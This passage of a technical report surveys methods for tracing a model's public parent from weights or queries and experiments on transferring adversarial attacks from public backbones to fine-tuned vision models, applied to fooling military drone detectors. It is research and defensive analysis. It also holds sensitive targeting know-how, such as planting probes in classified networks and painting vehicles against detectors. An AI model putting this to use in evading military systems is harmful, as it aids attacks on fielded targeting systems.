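An outsider who wants evidence about B instead of an assumption can start with documents. Research papers tend to be the most precise. A contract or tender may name a supplier or brand, as the Chinese army's tenders did with DeepSeek, but often leaves out the version. Many licences require developers to credit the components in their products, and the credit may appear in a manual or on a settings screen. Job notices tend to reveal the tools a developer's engineers use, such as a particular training library, but rarely the weights they start from.

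All of these documents can be out of date, and some developers omit a model's origin or lie about it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count of the models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, in which more than 60 percent had no documented parent. It also describes Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of another public model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. If civilian developers who publish their weights for anyone to inspect are this careless about origins, an analyst can infer little from a military contractor's silence about its base model.

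### Tests on captured weights

Technical tests can identify a model's parent without the developer's cooperation by looking for a fingerprint, a measurable trait that a model passes on to versions fine-tuned from it. Some publishers add one deliberately, which is called watermarking, but most models also have natural fingerprints. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) divides the tests for natural fingerprints into white-box methods, which inspect the model's weights or internal signals, and black-box methods, which only query the model.

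The white-box methods work because fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained model and does not rebuild it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, use this to trace language models. Each layer of such a model contains several matrices of weights. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits a matrix W into

W = UΣV<sup>T</sup>,

where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies a signal along each direction. The largest values reflect what the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning mainly changes directions with small values, so a fine-tuned model keeps nearly the same list of large ones as its parent.

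A developer could try to hide a model's origin by rescaling or reordering its weights in ways that leave its answers unchanged. For example, they could multiply one matrix in a layer, W<sub>v</sub>, by an invertible matrix C and cancel the effect in the next one, W<sub>o</sub>. Both matrices would then look different, but their product would not change:

(W<sub>o</sub>C<sup>−1</sup>)(CW<sub>v</sub>) = W<sub>o</sub>W<sub>v</sub>.

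Wang and colleagues therefore take their fingerprint from the singular values of such products. They tested two versions of the method on 55 pairs of models, some related and some not. The versions had F1 scores of 0.987 and 0.973 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). These scores are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the cut-off between "related" and "unrelated" that gave the best score on the same 55 pairs.

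Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that combines this test with three others and reads only a sample of the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. They tested it on models whose developers had documented the parent model. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates in all 13 scored cases, and it reported no relationship in any of 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With so few cases, the true error rate could still be several percent.

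Military developers often compress a model to fit a small processor, which can make the original model harder to identify. The tool matched one compressed copy of the language model Mistral-7B to the original with a similarity of 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. It could not read the main weights of a model that used another compression format, although it still ranked the right parent first. It also found no match for a model whose developers had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48. No test on weights can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an older one's answers, because the two models need not share any weights.

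A fingerprint can also indicate how much a model differs from its parent. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs of language models. The overall size of the weights in each layer separated unrelated models from models in the same series, but it gave scores close to 1 for every pair with a shared base. To tell those pairs apart, they measured how far each layer's main directions had rotated. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a tenth of a public instruction dataset, its alignment with the original fell to 0.976, and with the full dataset it fell to 0.889. Some official releases differed much more from their bases. The instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.208.

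Lineage tests have already been used in one dispute over a model's origins. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported that Pangu Pro MoE, a language model from the Chinese company Huawei, closely resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the correlation between the two models' layer statistics was 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Wang and colleagues later ran their own test and also found Pangu most similar to Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tuned version of it, but said they would need more evidence to confirm the link. Anyone who obtained the weights of a supposedly domestic Russian military model could use the same kind of test to check whether it descends from Qwen.

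These experiments used language models, whereas most captured drones that carry a neural network use it for vision. The comparison may be even easier for a detector with a frozen backbone, because the backbone's weights still match the public file unless the conversion for the drone's processor rounded or merged them. The match would be weaker if the developer had retrained every layer.

Anyone who can run such a test already has the weights of the captured version. Knowing which public model it was built from therefore mainly helps an attacker prepare for the next update, which will probably be built from the same one.

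### Tests that need only answers

Black-box tests do not require capturing the system, and the early results were encouraging. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) describes a test on 19 public image classifiers from five families. A small neural network was trained to predict a classifier's family from its outputs on a set of ordinary photographs. It was right 90.4 percent of the time after 100 queries and 94.8 percent after 1,000, compared with 20 percent by chance. But the classifiers were all unmodified downloads that did the same task.

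Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, took on a harder case, in which a developer has built a new service on a hidden public backbone. Their method makes a separate set of test images for each backbone on a list of candidates. It starts from random noise x′ and adjusts it until the candidate backbone f gives it nearly the same features as an ordinary photograph x, by minimising

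‖f(x′) − f(x)‖².

The noise still looks nothing like the photograph, and other backbones give the two images different features. The tester then sends both images to the service. If the service often gives them the same answer, it probably uses the candidate backbone.

The team built 18 image-classification services from six public backbones and three datasets. The method identified the correct backbone in 16 cases and returned no match in the other two. When the team removed the correct backbone from the candidate list in six of the cases, the method returned a wrong match once. They estimated the cost at about $100 per candidate. However, they had trained only a new classifier on top of each unchanged backbone, so the result does not cover a detector whose developer retrained all the layers.

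Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, did test models after fine-tuning, and their fingerprints are themselves adversarial examples. They take an image x that the original model classifies confidently and find the smallest change δ that makes the model switch to another label. They then push the image further in the same direction:

x* = x + τδ, with τ greater than 1.

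The choice of τ is a compromise. If x* is too close to the point where the label switches, a little fine-tuning can switch the label back. If it is too far away, unrelated models also give the new label, so the fingerprint no longer identifies the model.

On CIFAR-10, the team compared 120 modified copies of a classifier with 120 independently trained ones. They reported a 0.957 probability that a randomly chosen copy matches more of the fingerprints than a randomly chosen unrelated model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probability was 0.979 for fine-tuned copies and 0.756 for distilled ones. Adversarial examples designed on a parent model can therefore carry over to its fine-tuned descendants much more often than to unrelated models. However, the team had selected the examples for this property, and the fine-tuned copies did the same task as the original.

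*RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses strings of near-gibberish to identify language models. Fine-tuning data consists mostly of ordinary language, so training on it should do little to change a model's response to text that almost nobody would write. The method generates an improbable prompt, records the model's answer and adjusts the prompt until that answer becomes very likely. It does this for the base model and two fine-tuned versions at once, to find prompts whose answers are stable.

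The team supports the idea with a limit on how much one step of fine-tuning can change the probability of the recorded answer y to prompt x. With probability at least 1 − α,

|log p<sub>θ′</sub>(y | x) − log p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)| ≤ ηG²[ρ + (1 − ρ)√(2 ln(2/α)/n)] + O(η²).

Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step, η is the step size, G caps how strongly any example can pull on the weights, ρ is the share of fine-tuning prompts that are equally improbable, and n is the number of examples. The change is small if improbable prompts are rare and there are many examples. The experiments are better evidence than the formula, because the proof covers only a single step, while real fine-tuning takes many, and it assumes that the pulls of ordinary examples on the answer roughly cancel out.

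In controlled tests on four language models, 93 to 100 percent of the fingerprints still worked after fine-tuning. Results varied much more across nine derivatives of Llama 2 7B that other developers published. All the fingerprints worked on a Japanese version, but only 20 percent worked on Meditron, a medical model. None worked on five unrelated models, so even a few matches are strong evidence of descent. An operator can resist the test by filtering out improbable text, and such a filter stopped all the standard prompts. When Tsai and colleagues rewrote the prompts to look more natural, the filter stopped only 20 percent of them, and 80 percent of the fingerprints still worked on a fine-tuned model.

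### Systems that do not answer

These black-box methods all require someone to choose the model's inputs and see its outputs. With the settings that Fu and colleagues used, identifying which of six backbones a model uses takes about 310 images, each of which has to reach the model almost pixel for pixel. If the images were printed and shown to a drone, distance and motion would blur them. Changes in the drone's course would be a poor guide to the model's output, because they also depend on the confidence threshold, the tracker and perhaps a human pilot. There would probably be time to show an attack drone only one image.

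Published strike footage might help if it showed the detector's boxes and labels, because an outsider would then have some of the model's outputs, though not for images of their choosing. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, identified the base models of image generators from small batches of finished pictures, without sending any queries. They traced lightly modified generators to the right base in 551 of 576 batches, but succeeded in only 1 of 360 when developers had heavily retrained the generator for a new visual style. A drone detector would be much harder to trace, because it would have been retrained on aerial images and a few boxes on a video contain far less information about their source than a generated picture does.

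An outsider might get text into a language model on a classified network, for instance by planting a document online that an intelligence analyst later feeds to the model, but the answer would stay inside the network. The test becomes practical if the outsider recruits someone with an ordinary user account or captures a laptop that runs the model. A short list of prepared prompts could then be enough to identify the base model.

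## Theory: why models with a common origin fail on the same inputs

An adversary who has identified the public model behind a drone's detector still lacks the detector's fine-tuned weights. An attack computed on the public model will work on the drone only if fine-tuning left much of the model's sensitivity to its input unchanged. How much stays unchanged depends first on which layers the developer retrained.

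### The public part and the private part

Write the fielded model as

h(b(x)),

where x is the image, b is the backbone and h stands for the task layers that read its features. If the developer froze the backbone during fine-tuning, b in the drone is the same function as b in the public file. A disturbance δ that distorts the features on the attacker's computer then distorts them identically in the drone, apart from small rounding differences if the developer compressed the model. The attacker has to guess only how h responds. But h may ignore the features that changed. A disturbance that mainly affects features for sky and foliage could leave the detector's confidence in a truck almost untouched.

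One solution is to change the features as much as possible and hope that some of the change matters. The backbone attack of Arakelyan and colleagues does this by maximising

1 − cos(b(x), b(x + δ)),

which grows as the list of features turns away from its original direction. An attacker can also train their own task layers on photographs of trucks, to learn which features a truck detector is likely to use.

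If the developer retrained every layer, the drone's features no longer match the attacker's exactly. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, worked out the mismatch for models built on public video backbones. To compute an attack, software multiplies together one matrix per layer, A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>m</sub>, each describing how that layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Retraining changes each matrix by some amount E. The error in an attack computed on the public model therefore depends on

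(A<sub>1</sub> + E<sub>1</sub>)(A<sub>2</sub> + E<sub>2</sub>)…(A<sub>m</sub> + E<sub>m</sub>) − A<sub>1</sub>A<sub>2</sub>…A<sub>m</sub>.

If the backbone is frozen, E is zero in every backbone layer and only the task layers contribute. When the whole model is retrained, small changes can compound across layers. For example, if each of 20 layers kept 98 percent of the match and nothing cancelled out, about 67 percent would remain. In practice, the changes can cancel or reinforce one another, and the theorem does not limit their size.

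Experiments suggest that fine-tuned models usually stay fairly similar to their base models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that the internal representations of language models fine-tuned from one base remained extremely similar to the base's for up to 800 training steps, while those of independently trained models differed much more. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) tested a situation like the one the drone's adversary faces. They fine-tuned two image classifiers from the same model, using different data for each, and attacked one with adversarial examples made on the other. The attacks transferred better than between classifiers trained separately from scratch.

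### A first-order estimate

A simple formula estimates how much of an attack carries over. The gradient of a model's loss is the direction of change in the image that raises the loss fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. For a small disturbance, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the image. If the attacker moves the image along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss therefore rises by about

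ΔL ≈ ‖δ‖ · ‖∇L<sub>target</sub>‖ · cos φ.

The first term, ‖δ‖, is the size of the change to the image. The second is the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to the most damaging small change. φ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. Its cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the cosine is negative, the attack makes the target more confident in the right answer.

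Suppose, for illustration, that the change has size 0.5, the target's gradient has length 4, and the target's decision flips once its loss rises by 1.0.

| Model used to compute the attack | Cosine | Rise in the target's loss | Does the decision flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fielded model itself | 1 | 2.0 | Yes |
| A close relative | 0.7 | 1.4 | Yes |
| A nearly unrelated model | 0.05 | 0.1 | No |

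In this example, the attacker needs a cosine of at least 0.5. A better surrogate brings no further benefit once the decision has flipped, so an attacker doesn't need the exact weights if a full-knowledge attack would have been stronger than necessary. With a cosine of 0.05, the change would have to be ten times as large (size 5), and the straight-line approximation might no longer hold. But a target with a gradient of length 40 would flip at that cosine with the original change.

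The formula comes from *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018). Earlier researchers had noticed that attacks transferred better between models with similar gradients, and the derivation explained why. The formula measures the change to the input by its straight-line length. If the attacker can instead change each pixel only by a limited amount, the formula differs slightly, but gradient alignment still matters.

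Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers for handwritten digits and Android malware. The better a surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer transferred attacks came to doing as much damage as white-box attacks. Among models trained by the same method, simpler ones had smaller gradients and resisted attack better. A developer can therefore weaken attacks from any surrogate by training a smoother model.

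The same study found that simple surrogates tended to work best, even against complex targets, and did almost as well when trained on a fifth of the data, which reduces the value of knowing the component. An attacker could do considerable damage to a small classifier with a modest set of similar images and almost no knowledge of the target. Modern detectors are far larger and solve a harder problem, so this result may not carry over to them.

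### Where the estimate fails

Later measurements support the formula as a rough guide but not as a way to predict success rates. *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system, which share one architecture, with a few conventional networks. The average cosine between conventional networks of the same size that started from different random weights was −0.08. Attacks between them should have failed on average according to the formula, but half transferred when every attack used the same fixed limit on the change. The fly models had a higher average cosine of 0.14, and 61 percent of attacks transferred between them.

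When each change was just large enough to fool its source model, transfer fell to 15 percent between the fly models and 29 percent between the conventional networks. Transfer was now lower between the fly models, even though their gradients were better aligned. An average cosine can hide large differences between images, and a gradient describes a model's behavior only near the starting image. A larger change may produce an image that both models get wrong, even if their gradients at the starting image point in different directions.

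A low cosine can be more significant than it looks. In a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 colour values, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. In a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, they are typically within about 0.001. A cosine of 0.05 between two detectors' gradients at that size would be far above chance, although it might still be too small for an attack. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an average cosine of 0.024 between surrogates and unseen models under a standard attack, and 0.032 under a new method that looks for weaknesses common to several surrogates.

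The cosine is least informative for models trained to resist attack, because it is computed over the whole gradient, including the many pixels that have little effect on these models' output. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) therefore proposes comparing which pixels an attacker could use in each model, regardless of the exact size of the gradient there.

### Shared data without shared weights

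Two models can also fail on the same inputs because they learned from the same images, even if they have no weights in common. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation. In the paper's terms, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to the image. Many useful features are not robust. A texture might help a detector recognise trucks across thousands of photographs, yet be so faint that a tiny change to the pixels reverses it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the model learns the texture as well as robust features such as wheels.

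In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 picture slightly until a standard classifier mistook it for another class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. It was right 63.3 percent of the time when they had chosen the wrong classes at random, compared with 10 percent by guessing. The tiny alterations must have contained real information about cats, or the new classifier could not have learned to recognise them.

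This also explains why attacks transfer between models. If the fragile features are in the data, separately trained models will tend to find the same ones, and an attack that reverses those features will fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on mislabelled pictures made with one network. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by that network's adversarial examples. In the drone's case, an adversary who trained a different detector on COCO might still find attacks that work on a YOLO model.

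*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later narrowed this account. It found that the fragile features are much less useful in self-supervised training, in which a model learns from images without labels, and concluded that they are closer to shortcuts tied to one way of training than to general facts about the images. If so, an attacker who has the target's dataset but trains on it by a different method may end up with a model whose weaknesses differ from the target's.

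*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposes superposition as a mechanism for some of these shared failures. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and a push on one also moves others. Attacks can exploit this interference. The experiments used small artificial networks that had to squeeze several classes into fewer dimensions, and varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. With uncorrelated inputs, networks trained from different random weights arranged their features differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. With strong correlations across all classes, the data led the networks to nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent transferred.

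Stevinson and colleagues also found that patterns of interference in larger image classifiers were similar from one training run to the next. They stress that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) supports a causal link in toy models, where changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed the amount of superposition. Its experiments could not manipulate superposition in a real image classifier because there was no method for doing so.

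*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) tested the effects of shared design and shared data separately, using 60 detectors that combined six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. Under a standard set of attacks, sharing a design raised the transfer success rate by 22 percentage points, while sharing training data raised it by 3. Under an attack built to survive small rotations, shifts and noise, sharing a design added 13 points, sharing training data 19 and sharing pretraining 21.

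The second attack is closer to what a painted vehicle would need, because the camera's view of the vehicle keeps changing. For such attacks, public data may reveal more than the name of the architecture. But Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients. They also trained each detector only once, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the pattern.

### Can private training data serve as a key?

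In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which proposes a way to block transfer between neural networks, describes this principle as requiring a system to withstand enemy capture. By this standard, a drone's developer should assume that the enemy knows which YOLO model the drone uses, and ask whether the parts that remain private are enough to protect it.

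Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, but say it should generally be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible for an adversary to extract by querying the system.

The private fine-tuning images are arguably such a key. The developer can collect new ones and retrain, which changes the final weights and may stop attacks prepared against the old version from working. An adversary on the ground cannot query a drone in flight, so the images are unlikely to leak through queries.

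The developer can also design the private training to make transferred attacks less effective. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) describes image classifiers fine-tuned from public weights. Their gradients stayed strongly correlated with the original model's unless they were trained to reduce the correlation. When the gradients were nearly perpendicular, the new models resisted transferred attacks better, and their accuracy stayed within 5 percent of the original's. *TransferBreaker* (2026) proposes a related defence for speech recognition. It trains the fine-tuned model on disturbances computed from a blend of its own gradient and the public model's, so that the model learns to resist attacks that work on both. The developer can do this because the public weights are available to it as well as to the adversary.

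The case against treating the training images like a cipher key is stronger. A cipher's owner can generate a new key in a moment, whereas a new set of images takes time to collect and label, and the retrained detector needs testing before it is installed on every drone. An adversary who captures a drone also doesn't need the images, because the final weights are on board.

A private dataset also differs from a cryptographic key in that an approximation of it is useful to an attacker. In a good cipher, a key that is wrong in one digit produces gibberish, but a neural network with almost correct weights gives almost correct gradients. In the illustrative example, a surrogate with a cosine of 0.7 produced 70 percent of the full effect. A key is also random, whereas the private images show real tanks and trucks, and an adversary can photograph the same types of vehicle, often ones it owns. If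 fragile features come from the data, the adversary's images will probably teach a surrogate many of the same ones.

Such secrecy may give little protection. When Mamede and colleagues excluded every surrogate that had the target detector's design or its complete training data, at least one attack from the remaining surrogates still worked on an average of 64 percent of the images. This is an upper bound, because it assumes the attacker can find out which attack works on each image, and a drone gives little such feedback.

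Some researchers have tried to give neural networks a secret key, as in cryptography. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) assumes an attacker who knows the architecture and training data and can see the system's outputs, but does not know a secret transformation inside it. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to scramble each image before it enters the model. Changing that key requires retraining the model, so it is hardly quicker than replacing a private dataset. Public backbones are also trained on unscrambled images, and adapting one to scrambled images would probably use up some of the time and money saved by reusing it.

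*Sitatapatra* builds keys into the network. An enemy who captures one unit can still find inputs that fool it, but those inputs should not transfer to a unit with a different key. According to the paper, individual keys would be impractical for mass-market products that sell for a few dollars. Expendable drones cost more than that, but their makers have similar reasons to load identical software onto every unit.

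Fine-tuning data is therefore worth keeping private, because secrecy can make attacks less reliable and force an adversary to do more work. But this secrecy is a poor substitute for a secret key, and a developer who relies on it should test the detector against an attacker who has the public weights and a good collection of similar images.

### The angle in a real system

Theory cannot predict the cosine similarity between a public model's gradient and a fielded one's, because it depends on how long the developer trained the model, on which images and with what settings. For instance, *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) reports a median cosine similarity of about 0.25 between the gradients of CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the similarity approached zero as the learning rate changed. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and a developer can change it without collecting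 new images.

Whether an attack transfers also depends partly on chance. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates trained in the same way from different random weights, using 10,000 adversarial examples from each and 100 target models. The two surrogates gave the same result on whether an attack would transfer in only about 80 percent of cases. Even an adversary who copies the developer's whole training recipe therefore cannot be sure that a particular attack will work.

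The developer has both sets of weights and can therefore measure the angle before the drone flies. The calculation is quick and does not require simulating an attack. Unless the adversary captures a drone, they have to infer the angle from their own models.

None of the cosines above comes from a military detector. An attacker who paints a vehicle controls only the pixels that show it, so the cosine should compare the two models' gradients on those pixels rather than over the whole image. It should also be measured over the range of distances, viewpoints and lighting in which the drone might see the vehicle.

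## Laboratory experiments on vision models built from public backbones

Outsiders cannot measure how closely a fielded model's gradients match those of the public model it came from, but researchers can simulate an attack in a laboratory. They download a public backbone, fine-tune it as a developer would, and attack the resulting model using only the information an outsider might have.

### One backbone, many descendants

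Arakelyan and colleagues, whose four-part notation describes what an attacker knows, ran one of the broadest experiments. They started with 21 public image backbones trained without labels, for example by predicting the colours of grey photographs. From each backbone they built classifiers for four public datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar, but with 100 classes), Oxford Flowers and Oxford Pets. They added either one or three new layers to the backbone, then trained either the whole network or only the new layers. Combining these options gives 336 classifiers. The paper reports 352, probably because the team trained another 16 for a later test.

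Each classifier was the target in turn, and the other classifiers built from the same backbone served as surrogates. Each surrogate represented an attacker with a particular gap in their knowledge, such as one who knew the dataset but wrongly assumed that the developer had frozen the backbone. The paper reports about 20,000 comparisons, but only about 5,000 pairings of target and surrogate are possible within the same backbone, so the total presumably counts each pair under several attacks.

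The team also tested its backbone attack, which needs no surrogate because it distorts the public backbone's own features.

Surrogate attacks weakened most when the attacker was wrong about which layers the developer had retrained, and next most when the attacker had the wrong dataset. The number of new layers hardly mattered. Surrogate attacks were nearly as successful as white-box attacks only against targets with a frozen backbone. Against fully retrained targets, extra knowledge about the training hardly helped. The backbone attack beat almost all the surrogate attacks, and the team describes it as highly effective regardless of how the developer had tuned the target.

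Full retraining stopped most surrogate attacks but not the backbone attack. One plausible explanation is that full retraining moves both the target's and the surrogate's weights away from the public ones, usually in different directions, so the surrogate can end up further from the target than the public backbone is. A surrogate attack also exploits the boundaries between the surrogate's own classes, which may differ from the target's.

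The two results are therefore compatible, but it is unclear what success rate "highly effective" describes. The paper charts the comparison as average differences from white-box success, and neither its text nor its tables give the backbone attack's success rate on fully retrained targets. The safest reading is that full retraining weakened the backbone attack less than it weakened the others.

### How far the results reach

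The paper's only table of transfer rates gives an average for each backbone on each dataset. They range from 48 to 90 percent on CIFAR-10, 64 to 99 percent on CIFAR-100, 44 to 50 percent on Oxford Pets and 25 to 50 percent on Oxford Flowers. These rates include every altered image that the target misclassified, even those it would have misclassified without an attack. The highest rates on CIFAR-100, all about 98 or 99 percent, came from backbones trained by colouring photographs, an early method, and some of those errors may have had nothing to do with the attack.

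The rates on flowers and pets are probably a better guide for a military developer. Arakelyan and colleagues say that surrogate attacks are weaker on specialised datasets, and aerial images of armoured vehicles are more specialised than photographs of cats and dogs.

The comparison with black-box attacks is weak because the black-box attacker could send the target only 10 queries per image. According to the same paper, such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. An attacker with an account on a commercial service could send far more than 10, but even 10 is unrealistic against a drone in flight, which answers no queries.

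The paper concludes that having the backbone's weights helps an attacker about as much as knowing everything about the target's training except the final weights. To test this, the team trained two sets of classifiers from one ResNet-50 backbone, using one set as targets and the other as surrogates. The training recipes differed only in batch size, the number of images processed between updates, so the final weights differed. On average, the backbone attack did at least as well as an attack from the matching surrogate.

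But both attackers had the backbone, because every surrogate in the study started from the same backbone as its target. The only attacker without it was the one with 10 queries. The test therefore shows that an attacker who already has the right backbone gains little by learning the rest of the recipe, but it does not show how much an attacker would lose by having the wrong backbone.

### An attacker with the wrong backbone

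An experiment by Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, supplies part of the missing comparison. They tried to make the target model give a label of the attacker's choice, although the attacker did not know what task the developer had trained it for. This is harder than causing just any error.

Their solution was to choose a picture t, such as a photograph of a sheep, and to alter other pictures until the public backbone gave them nearly the same features as t. In the notation h(b(x)), where b is the backbone and h the task layers,

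if b(x + δ) ≈ b(t), then usually h(b(x + δ)) = h(b(t)).

The task layers will probably assign the altered picture the same label as the sheep, whatever that label is. The attacker can therefore choose the output without knowing the possible labels.

The team tested the attack on ten small ResNet-18 backbones, all pretrained on CIFAR-10. The targets classified pictures from CIFAR-10, STL-10 or Animals-10, three public datasets of ten classes each. On average, the targets gave the attacker's chosen label to 61 to 100 percent of pictures, depending on which dataset the attacker had and which the target used. The average was lowest when the attacker had only CIFAR-10 pictures and the target classified Animals-10. In that case, success on individual backbones ranged from 21 to 98 percent.

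The team then prepared attacks on one backbone and tried them on others. The published average success rates of 61 to 83 percent include each backbone's attack on itself, which always succeeded. Without those cases, the averages are 56 to 81 percent. Knowing the exact backbone therefore raised the average success rate by roughly 20 to 45 percentage points in this experiment. It also made the attack much more reliable, because success rates with the wrong backbone ranged from under 4 percent to almost 100.

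Even the wrong backbones had the same architecture and pretraining images as the target model's backbone and differed only in pretraining method, so a real adversary who guessed wrong might do worse. But an adversary who wants to hide a vehicle does not need the target model to give a particular wrong label, and a wrong guess should matter less for that easier goal.

The attack also relied on a separate disturbance for each picture. When the team used one fixed disturbance for every picture, average success fell from nearly 100 percent to 76 percent on STL-10, 35 percent on CIFAR-10 and 9 percent on Animals-10. Paint on a vehicle is similarly fixed, because it can't be changed between frames of video.

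Fixed patterns did better at causing errors of any kind. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, made a single patch for each of 14 kinds of pretrained backbone and pasted it into the bottom right corner of every picture, covering 3 percent of the area. The method needs neither the pretraining data nor knowledge of the downstream task, although in half of the tests the attacker's own pictures came from the pretraining dataset. Average success rates ranged from 78 to 95 percent across the backbones. But the attacked models assigned one label to a whole picture. A detector labels each object separately, so a patch in the corner may not stop it from recognizing a truck elsewhere in the scene.

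### Does retraining every layer help?

In an early study, *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, Rezaei and Liu (2019) attacked face-recognition systems built on a public face model. Knowing only the public model, they created images that a system trained to recognise five people accepted as one of the five. On average, 88 percent of the images succeeded on the first try with at least 99 percent confidence. Retraining more layers weakened the attack but made the system worse at recognising faces, because the developer had too few photographs to train so many weights.

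*Two Sides of the Same Coin*, by Zhang and colleagues, found that a model could remain highly vulnerable to attacks computed on the original even after all of its weights were fine-tuned. In one test, a classifier of handwritten digits was fine-tuned on a second set of digits. Attacks computed on the original cut the new classifier's accuracy to 17.5 percent, while a classifier trained from scratch stayed above 80 percent under the same attacks. The attacks transferred better when the two sets of digits looked alike. This is mildly encouraging for a drone's developer, because aerial views look quite different from COCO's everyday photographs.

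Zheng and colleagues made a more direct comparison on larger models. They fine-tuned three public vision transformers on ten datasets in three ways. The transformers had the same design but different pretraining. One way of fine-tuning was to retrain all the weights. The other two were LoRA and AdaptFormer, lighter methods that freeze the original weights and train small added parts. The attacker had only the public model. The table gives the percentage of altered images that the fine-tuned models got wrong, averaged over the ten datasets.

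| Pretraining method | All weights retrained | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg (learns from labelled images) | 96.4 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| MAE (fills in hidden parts of images) | 94.8 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| DINO (matches different views of an image) | 88.1 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| Average | 93.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 |

Full retraining lowered the attack's average success rate by only about two points, almost entirely because of the DINO model. On photographs of house numbers, the attack succeeded against that model 37 percent of the time after full retraining, compared with 78 percent under LoRA. The other two models showed no comparable gain on the same photographs. Full retraining could therefore protect a developer's model substantially, but the developer would have to test the model to confirm this.

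Lei and colleagues also let the developer retrain the backbone. Their targeted attack still succeeded in 84 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the backbone. They explain that a pretrained backbone's weights are already close to a good solution and barely move during fine-tuning. That is believable for their test, in which the developer retrained on STL-10, a dataset much like the one used for pretraining, but less convincing for a detector that must learn to recognise tanks from above.

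"Full fine-tuning" can therefore change a model's features slightly or extensively. The experiments do not show which is true of a typical drone's model. A developer would learn more by plotting the attack's success against the amount of retraining than by comparing fully retrained models with frozen ones.

Full retraining needs more memory and computing time than training only the last layers, and it can reduce accuracy when data is scarce. Ultralytics' software retrains every layer by default, so its users' detectors already have whatever protection this gives. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues and by Lei and colleagues, attacks computed on the unchanged public backbone usually worked without further adaptation.

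### From classifiers to detectors

Most of these experiments used classifiers, but Zheng and colleagues also attacked a detector built from a public MAE backbone and fine-tuned on COCO. Their attack on the backbone lowered the detector's mean average precision from 51.5 to 35.6, a loss of about 31 percent, whereas the same attack fooled classifiers more than 90 percent of the time.

The two measures are not directly comparable, and the team altered only a square region in the upper left of each image, so an attack on a larger area might have done more damage. Even so, the result gives reason not to apply success rates from classifiers to a drone. The experiment is also one of the few in which an attacker had a detector's public backbone but not the detector itself.

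More often, researchers make a patch on one complete detector and paste it digitally into images that another detector examines. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of pedestrian detectors for roadside cameras, reports a sharp difference between families:

| Patch made on | Patch tested on | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87 |
| YOLO versions | Faster R-CNN | 4–30 |
| YOLO versions | D-DETR, a transformer | 16–62 |
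| D-DETR | YOLO versions | about 74 |

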